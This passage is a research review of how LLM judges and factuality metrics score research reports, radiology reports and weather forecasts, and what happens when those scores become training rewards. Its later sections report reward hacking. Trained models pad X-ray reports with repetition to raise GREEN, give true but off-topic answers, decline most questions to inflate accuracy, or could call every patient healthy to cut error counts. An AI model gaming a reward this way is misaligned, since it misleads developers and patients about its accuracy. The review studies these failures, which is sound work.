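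Agreement on answer recall more than doubled when the experts and the judge used the same measure. A judge whose coverage grades don't match expert preferences may therefore still be grading coverage reasonably well. Agreement on citation precision did not improve, probably because the experts chose which claims to grade while the judge graded all of them. Agreement was higher in the later study, where both judged the same 80 claims.

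The judge's overall score agreed with near-experts' preferences 65.0% of the time and with deep experts' preferences 57.3% of the time. Hwang and colleagues conclude that LLM judges can stand in for a general researcher but not yet for a specialist. They may be right, but this comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion. It uses 60 near-expert pairs and 75 deep-expert pairs, so the margin of error on the difference is about 16 points. The questions also differed between the two settings, and another system replaced Elicit in the deep-expert setting.

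A smaller follow-up gives better evidence. Experts reviewed 151 passages whose relevance they and the judge had disagreed about, and could read the judge's reasoning where available. Near-experts and deep experts both insisted on their own answer in only 15% to 17% of cases. Near-experts more often switched to the judge's answer, while deep experts more often called the disagreement a matter of opinion. Near-experts may agree with the judge so often partly because they are easier to persuade.

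The experts also valued different things. One expert's preferences followed their own scores for relevance and answer recall, while another's depended much more on citation recall, so no fixed average of the four measures can match both experts' preferences.

Changing the judge model did not change the results much. Hwang and colleagues regraded the reports with six judges, counting Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without extended reasoning as two. Agreement with the experts' preferences ranged from 51.5% for GPT-5 to 57.1% for Claude without reasoning, and the system-level correlation ranged from 0.40 to 0.53. Pearson correlations between the judges' scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.92. Agreement with experts therefore probably depends more on the four measures and on differences between experts than on which judge is used. However, all six judges date from 2025, so the test is weak evidence about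 current models.

### Breaking up the overall mark

Later benchmarks try to improve the judge by giving it narrower questions or more information. In *LiveResearchBench*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) initially asked judges for a single mark on each criterion, such as consistency or depth of analysis. According to the paper, the marks matched human judgments less than 60% of the time, even with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A conference presentation by Wang and colleagues puts the figure below 50% for marks from 1 to 5. The judges' explanations suggested that once a judge had formed a good general impression, it rarely checked the report in detail, so it missed errors and gave inflated marks.

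The researchers replaced the single mark with a different procedure for each criterion, and averaged two judges.

| Criterion | What the judges do | Reported agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Answer ten yes/no questions | 98.3% |
| Coverage | Answer yes/no questions written for the task | 100% |
| Depth of analysis | Compare two reports side by side | 92.5% |
| Internal consistency | List every contradiction | 82% |
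| Missing citations | List every claim that needs a citation and lacks one | 85.9% |
| Citation accuracy | Open each link and compare it with the claim | 87.1% |

The improvement is probably real but smaller than it appears, because these numbers and the earlier figure measure different things. For presentation and coverage, a person first answered each question alone, then read three judges' answers and reasons and chose the judge that came closest. Choosing either Gemini or GPT-5 counted as agreement. On a yes/no question, two judges who disagree can't both be wrong, so a pair always scores at least as high as its better member. For presentation, Gemini alone reached 95.0% and GPT-5 alone 85.0%.

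The figures for consistency and missing citations are the share of 128 flagged problems that a person confirmed. They measure false alarms but not missed problems, so a judge that flagged one real contradiction and missed nineteen others would score 100%.

Only citation accuracy compares claims with evidence, and the main ranking leaves it out. When grading consistency and missing citations, the judge is explicitly told to ignore whether the facts are right. Open Deep Research, an open-source agent, had the highest average on the four ranked criteria, at 73.7 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5 with web search at 73.1. On market analysis tasks, though, its reports averaged 92 citation errors, against 65 for GPT-5. In 68 of the 92, the link worked and was relevant but did not support the claim. Reports with more citations have more chances for such errors, but the average score does not reflect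 them.

### Giving the judge an expert's notes

DEER, the benchmark by Han and colleagues that traces uncited claims back to earlier citations, has 50 tasks that experts adapted from very difficult exam questions. A judge scores the 101 items of a fixed rubric from 1 to 10. For each task, one expert wrote a list of specific statements about what a good report should contain, and a second expert reviewed it.

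Han and colleagues added the parts one at a time to see which helped. Two experts rated each of 45 reports, and five judge models graded the same reports. The table shows the results averaged over the five judges.

| What the judge received | Pearson correlation with experts | Pairs in the experts' order | Agreement among the five judges (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for one overall grade | 0.64 | 66% | 0.46 |
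| Broad criteria as well | 0.67 | 80% | 0.32 |
| The 101 detailed items as well | 0.62 | 78% | 0.33 |
| Expert guidance as well | 0.75 | 84% | 0.55 |
| *One expert compared with another* | *0.81* | *79%* | |

Detailed items alone slightly lowered the correlation, and the judges agreed less with one another than when they gave one overall grade. The guidance raised every figure. This fits the tests with planted errors, in which judges did much better when they had the correct facts. A judge can apply a question such as "is the analysis sound?" only if it has information about what a sound analysis would include.

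The judges' 84% and the experts' own 79% are not directly comparable if the judges' figure uses an average of the two experts. Han and colleagues did not test the guidance without the 101 items, so the items may be unnecessary. Experts must write the guidance in advance for each question, so it works for a benchmark but not for a question that a user has just asked.

Han and colleagues tested DEER's separate claim checker against human labels, and its best version had an F1 of 0.92 for deciding whether a source supports a claim. It did worse at the earlier step of sorting claims into six types, with an F1 of at most 0.69. Because it checks only three of those types, it may skip some claims that need checking. The comparison with experts covered the rubric grades, so it is unknown whether the claim checks bring DEER's overall score closer to the experts'.

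DEER's results show why a benchmark should score the integrity of a report's information as well as its analysis and format. GPT-5 with extended reasoning scored almost the same without web search as with it for sound analysis (6.2 and 6.1 out of 10) and format (8.1 and 8.2), but its score for information integrity was 2.1 without search and 5.6 with it.

### Counting what a report covers

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) changed how the judge's answers are combined. Its program starts from a Wikipedia article, follows links up to three steps and arranges the topics in a tree. Each link becomes a yes/no item, such as whether a report on "roguelike" games explains that the 1980 game *Rogue* gave the genre its name. The benchmark has 144 tasks and 44,102 items, about 300 per task.

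A simple count of covered items treats scattered facts and a connected explanation alike. DRBench Pro calculates breadth and depth for each point in the tree, starting at the outer ends, where both are 1 if the report covers the point and 0 if it does not. For other points:

Breadth = 0.6x + 0.4 × (average breadth of the follow-up points)

Depth = 0.25x + 0.75d × (0.75 + 0.25x)

Here x is 1 if the report covers the point itself and 0 otherwise. d is a weighted average of the follow-up points' depth, ordered from best to worst, with each point counting half as much as the one before it. The overall score is the square root of breadth times depth.

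In a simplified branch, the first point is that *Rogue* gave the genre its name. The two follow-up points are that characters in *Rogue* die permanently and that the game spread with a version of the Unix operating system.

| What the report covers | Share of points | Breadth | Depth | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First point only | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Both follow-up points only | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
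| First point and one follow-up point | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The last two reports each cover two of the three points, but the connected one scores much higher.

Three experts rated 72 reports, six for each of 12 tasks, for breadth, depth and overall quality. Within a task, Kendall's tau between the benchmark's scores and the average expert rating was 0.70 for breadth, 0.73 for depth and 0.75 overall. A plain count of covered items had an overall tau of 0.51. For six reports, the benchmark would put about 13 of the 15 pairs in the experts' order and the plain count about 11. Both used the same judge's answers, so the gain comes entirely from the benchmark's formula.

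These correlations are far above the report-level 0.25 for ScholarQA-CS2, but the tests differ. Here the experts rated the qualities the benchmark was designed to score, and averaging three ratings reduces the noise in individual opinions.

The judge's yes/no answers also agreed well with human-reviewed labels, with an average F1 of 0.89 over 12 reports. But the items only measure whether a report mentions a fact, so a report that covered them all would lose no points for adding twenty false statements.

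Which model writes the items also matters, as it did for ScholarQA-CS2. Claude Opus 4.8 built the benchmark, and Claude Opus 5 came first. When the researchers rebuilt ten tasks with Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, Claude Opus 5 still led, but its margin over Grok 4.5 fell from 5.6 points to 2.6.

### The case for using judges anyway

Cost is the most obvious argument for using LLM judges. At $31 an hour, ranking three reports cost Hwang and colleagues about $25 per expert, and scoring them on the four measures cost about $47. DEER grades a report for about a dollar or less. The gap is wider in finance, where experts needed tens of hours to grade each investment report for *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026). That is too slow for developers who want to test every new version of a system.

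Judges can also grade what claim precision ignores. Answer recall measures omissions, and answer relevance penalises true but irrelevant paragraphs.

The third argument is that LLM judges now agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts judged each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert more often than two experts agreed with each other, which was 58% of the time. It also matched the majority of experts on eight of the ten pairs. This is encouraging, but ten pairs is a small sample.

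This argument is weaker for factual correctness. A judge can match experts who often disagree and still be inaccurate, as the meteorologists' audit showed, and an expert's preference for an answer does not show that its facts are correct. *InsightPro* (2026) tested a newer judge, GPT-6 Astra, on 72 research ideas that three experts had scored on six criteria. On average, the judge's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, and the experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57. The judge matched the experts' level of agreement on every criterion except soundness, which was the criterion closest to correctness and the one on which the experts agreed least.

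## What happens when a score becomes a training target

Developers use factuality scores both to compare models and to train them. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the developer collects pairs of answers in advance, and the model learns to favour the better answer in each pair.

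A metric has to be more robust for training than for evaluation. To compare two finished systems, it only has to rank their reports correctly. During training, the model produces thousands of variations, and any feature that raises the score becomes more common, whether or not it makes the reports more accurate. If the metric ignores repetition, or invented claims on subjects the reference doesn't cover, training won't discourage them. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score by exploiting such flaws.

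### Repetition in X-ray reports

GREEN scores a radiology report by dividing the number of matched findings by the number of matched findings plus significant errors. Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) used it in *CheXalign* to create preference data without paying radiologists. They had the model CheXagent write four reports for each of about 80,000 chest X-ray studies, scored them with GREEN against the radiologist's report, and paired each study's highest- and lowest-scoring reports for training.

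CheXagent's reports averaged 56 words before DPO, compared with 58 for the radiologists' reports. After DPO, with GREEN also used to choose the training settings, CheXagent's reports averaged 140 words. Hein and colleagues read the longer reports and found that the extra text was mostly repetition.

The figure of 2.51 is the largest among the five training methods, and the other four produced reports 1.13 to 2.00 times as long. With a newer model, CheXagent-2, DPO increased the length by 30%, but that model's reports had been shorter than the radiologists', so the increase brought them close to the length of the radiologists' reports.

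GREEN's formula allows this because repetition reduces the weight of omissions in the score. Suppose a report is as long as the reference and has four matched findings, one false finding and three omissions. The table shows what happens if the report repeats its full text and GREEN's language model counts each repeat as a new finding.

| Copies of the report | Matched | False | Omitted | GREEN | Length-controlled GREEN |
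|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 12 | 3 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.22 |

Each copy adds more matched and false findings, but the number of omissions stays at three. With enough copies, the score approaches the report's claim precision of 0.80, which is the score it would get with no omissions.

The last column is Hein and colleagues' remedy:

Length-controlled GREEN = GREEN / max(words in the report / words in the reference, 1)

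They used this score to choose among the trained versions but did not retrain the models with it. The selected DPO version produced reports 1.23 times the original length. Another training method, KTO, which learns from single reports labelled good or bad, raised GREEN from 0.249 to 0.328 without changing report length. However, the correction also penalises reports that are longer because they include correct detail.

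Hein and colleagues checked the gains with a different measure, CheXbert, which compares the conditions mentioned in two reports. The original CheXagent averaged 47.9. The versions trained on GREEN's pairs averaged 48.1 to 51.7. Those trained on pairs chosen by BERTScore, a general measure of word similarity, averaged 53.0 to 54.6. Hein and colleagues suggest that training exploited GREEN's weaknesses more than BERTScore's. With CheXagent-2, however, GREEN's pairs led to the higher score, 56.4 compared with 55.0 for BERTScore's. CheXbert is also a weak check, as its results on the *RadEval* data showed. A radiologist reviewed three cases, too few to show whether the reports had become safer.

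### One reward, three judges

*Zephyrus-R1* trained its weather agents with a combined reward. An LLM judge, GPT-OSS, scored each report on a rubric and on claim F1, both against a forecaster's discussion:

Reward = w × rubric score + (1 − w) × claim F1

A program adjusted w during training, giving less weight to whichever score varied more among the agent's reports. The rubric's weight stayed between 0.54 and 0.71. The agent received a fixed penalty unless the server recorded that it had retrieved both current and forecast data, so it could not earn a reward for a plausible forecast written without that data. The prompt also asked for about 250 to 350 words, which left little room for padding.

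The researchers tested the trained agents on 197 later weather situations, using GPT-OSS and two judges that were not used in training. The table shows claim F1 for the smaller, 4-billion-parameter model. The scores before training are calculated from the published scores after training and percentage gains.

| Judge | Before | After | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS (used in training) | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 67% |
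| Gemma | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 24% |
| Mistral | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 60% |

The percentage gains alone are not evidence of reward hacking. The largest is under GPT-OSS, the training judge, which could mean that the model learned that judge's habits. But GPT-OSS is also the strictest of the three judges, so its scores started lowest and a small improvement is a large percentage gain. In points, the gain under GPT-OSS is the smallest.

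On rubric scores, the larger trained model, with 27 billion parameters, led GPT-5.6-Luna, which did not train on this reward. Its lead was 0.09 under GPT-OSS, the training judge, but 0.07 under Gemma and 0.03 under Mistral, the two independent judges. The smaller leads suggest that part of the improvement was specific to the training judge. On claim F1, GPT-5.6-Luna scored higher than the trained model under both independent judges.

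Scores rose under all three judges, so the improvement was not just a quirk of GPT-OSS, but the judges could share weaknesses. All three used the same reference reports, definitions and formula, so an agent that learned to make vague claims, or to invent claims on subjects the forecaster skipped, could score well with every judge. No expert compared reports from before and after training. The researchers trained each version only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary from run to run.

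### When the target stays flat

Zheng and colleagues used claim F1, their main measure, to choose training examples for WeatherSyn. They had the model write 40 forecasts for each weather situation set aside for this stage and scored each forecast day separately. They assembled the preferred forecasts from days with a perfect F1 and the rejected ones from the lowest-scoring days, which gave them 1,241 pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO).

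Overall claim F1 nevertheless stayed at 0.59. It rose slightly for wind and pressure systems but fell from 0.43 to 0.36 for fronts. The overlap metrics barely changed. The share of first places from experts still rose from 17% to 29% for factual consistency and from 15% to 30% for summary quality.

Choosing examples by claim F1 therefore did not inflate claim F1 at this stage, possibly because an earlier stage, which did raise the score, had already trained the model on forecast days with a perfect F1. The experts' view of summary quality improved as much as their view of the facts, so DPO may mainly have improved the writing.

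### Five methods on one benchmark

Both weather projects tested their own training methods, while Amatya and colleagues reproduced five of other researchers' published methods for making models more factual. They first rebuilt each method in its original setting, and none fully matched its published results. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B with each method and scored the results the same way.

A score can rise while a model becomes less useful, as happened in one original KnowRL setting. KnowRL's published accuracy score counts only the questions a model attempts. On 500 short questions, the score rose from 2.0% to 5.7% after training, close to the published gain. But the trained model declined to answer 93% of the questions, up from 10% before training, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

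The next table gives the results of the common test. F1@20 is the claim F1 for biographies with a target of 20 supported facts, calculated after a language model removed irrelevant claims. SimpleQA and TruthfulQA consist of short questions, and their columns show the share of all questions answered correctly.

| Method | Claim precision, biographies | F1@20, biographies | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
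| Original model | 0.351 | 0.325 | 3.4% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 0.338 | 0.324 | 3.2% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 0.343 | 0.326 | 3.2% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 0.281 | 0.291 | 3.2% | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 0.342 | 0.342 | 5.2% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.374 | 0.036 | 4.9% | 17.0% |

Only two of the five methods scored significantly higher than the original model, each on one measure. FAITH had higher precision on biographies once irrelevant claims were removed, but it wrote three-word biographies. FactGRPO's F1@20 was 0.017 higher, but whether that gain was significant depended on the exact target.

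FactGRPO lost 18.5 points on TruthfulQA and FAITH lost 24.6. A second judge gave higher scores overall but also found large drops for both. On SimpleQA their accuracy rose slightly, but they gave many more wrong answers because they declined fewer questions. The original model declined 81% of the 1,000 questions, FactGRPO declined 41% and FAITH declined none. The published rates imply about 154 wrong answers from the original model, 534 from FactGRPO and 951 from FAITH.

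Both methods begin with a supervised stage, in which the model learns to copy example answers, and apply the reward afterward. By the end of that stage, TruthfulQA accuracy had already fallen to 23.6% for FactGRPO and 16.5% for FAITH, so the rewards didn't cause the drops, but they didn't reverse them either. FAITH's examples were short answers to quiz questions, which explains its three-word biographies.

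The study is a weak test of what the methods can do at full scale. Amatya and colleagues trained FactGRPO for 400 steps, about 11% of the published number of steps, and updated a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. Under FactGRPO's original protocol, precision on biographies rose by 1.1 points, compared with a published gain of 21.2 points. They also trained each method only once.

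### Paying for relevance and detail

FactGRPO's designers had expected models to exploit a simple reward. In early experiments, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that rewarding precision alone produced much shorter answers. Rewarding detail as well still left room for irrelevant facts. Asked who Leon Wildes was, one model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. Their reward therefore has three parts:

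Reward = S / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × J

S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. J is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer over the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ set the weights of detail and relevance.

With the released weights, λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, an off-topic answer can earn a higher reward than an on-topic one. An on-topic answer that has 12 of 20 claims supported and wins the judge's comparison earns 12/21 + 0.1, or 0.67. An off-topic answer with 18 of 20 claims supported earns 18/21, or 0.86, even if it loses the comparison.

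Amatya and colleagues found supported but irrelevant answers in a version of the model they had trained without the relevance term. Asked about a humorist named Shaolin, it described the Shaolin Temple in China and scored 0.84 for factual support. Adding the term made no measurable difference at their scale. They call such answers reward hacking, but their data show only that the reward permits them. The trained model's biographies contained about 1.1 supported but irrelevant claims each, compared with 1.4 for the original model. On the other set of long answers, the trained model averaged 4.4 and the original 4.0.

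Chen and colleagues report much better results from their full training run. Over six benchmarks, precision rose by 23.1 points on average, the answers contained 23% more supported facts, and an LLM judge found them no less helpful. They used a fast version of VeriScore in training and the original for the final test. Using two versions guards against errors specific to one, but both give credit for off-topic true claims.

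Chen and colleagues also controlled for length in a DPO baseline. Accurate answers tend to be shorter, so training on pairs with unmatched lengths can teach a model to write less, the opposite of the effect with GREEN. They kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most about 10% and whose precision differed by more than 0.1.

### All-or-nothing rewards and error counts

A simpler reward gives a model less to exploit. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave an answer a reward of 1 if a language model found no contradiction between it and a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. Repetition and padding can't raise the reward of an answer that already scores 1, or offset an error in one that scores 0.

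But this reward encourages short answers. If each claim has a 98% chance of being right, an answer with ten claims earns the reward 82% of the time and one with thirty claims only 55% of the time. To counter this, the researchers penalised the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. They report that it then made nearly the same number of correct claims and far fewer false ones.

In long answers from the researchers' 8-billion-parameter model, the share of incorrect claims fell from 76.2% to 45.8%, compared with 51.7% for a model rewarded with VeriScore. The results section gives the starting rate as 61.9%, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, the model's score fell by 1.4%, while the VeriScore version's fell by 22.8%. The loss was small partly because the researchers stopped training if the score on any general benchmark,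 including AlpacaEval, fell by more than 10%.

The reward penalizes only contradictions, so invented claims that the pages don't address go unpenalized during training, as neutral claims do in *Zephyrus-R1*. The final test counted unsupported claims as incorrect, so the reported improvement doesn't depend on ignoring them. Amatya and colleagues did not include this method in their comparison.

Counting errors is another way to remove the benefit of repetition. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) scores a radiology report by its number of clinically significant errors, including omissions. In the table of copied reports, repeating a correct finding would leave this count unchanged. The score was designed for evaluation, and training on it could create a different problem. Most of the CT models tested in the paper wrote reports with more significant errors than a standard normal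 report written without looking at the scan. A model trained to minimise the count could therefore improve its score by describing every patient as healthy.
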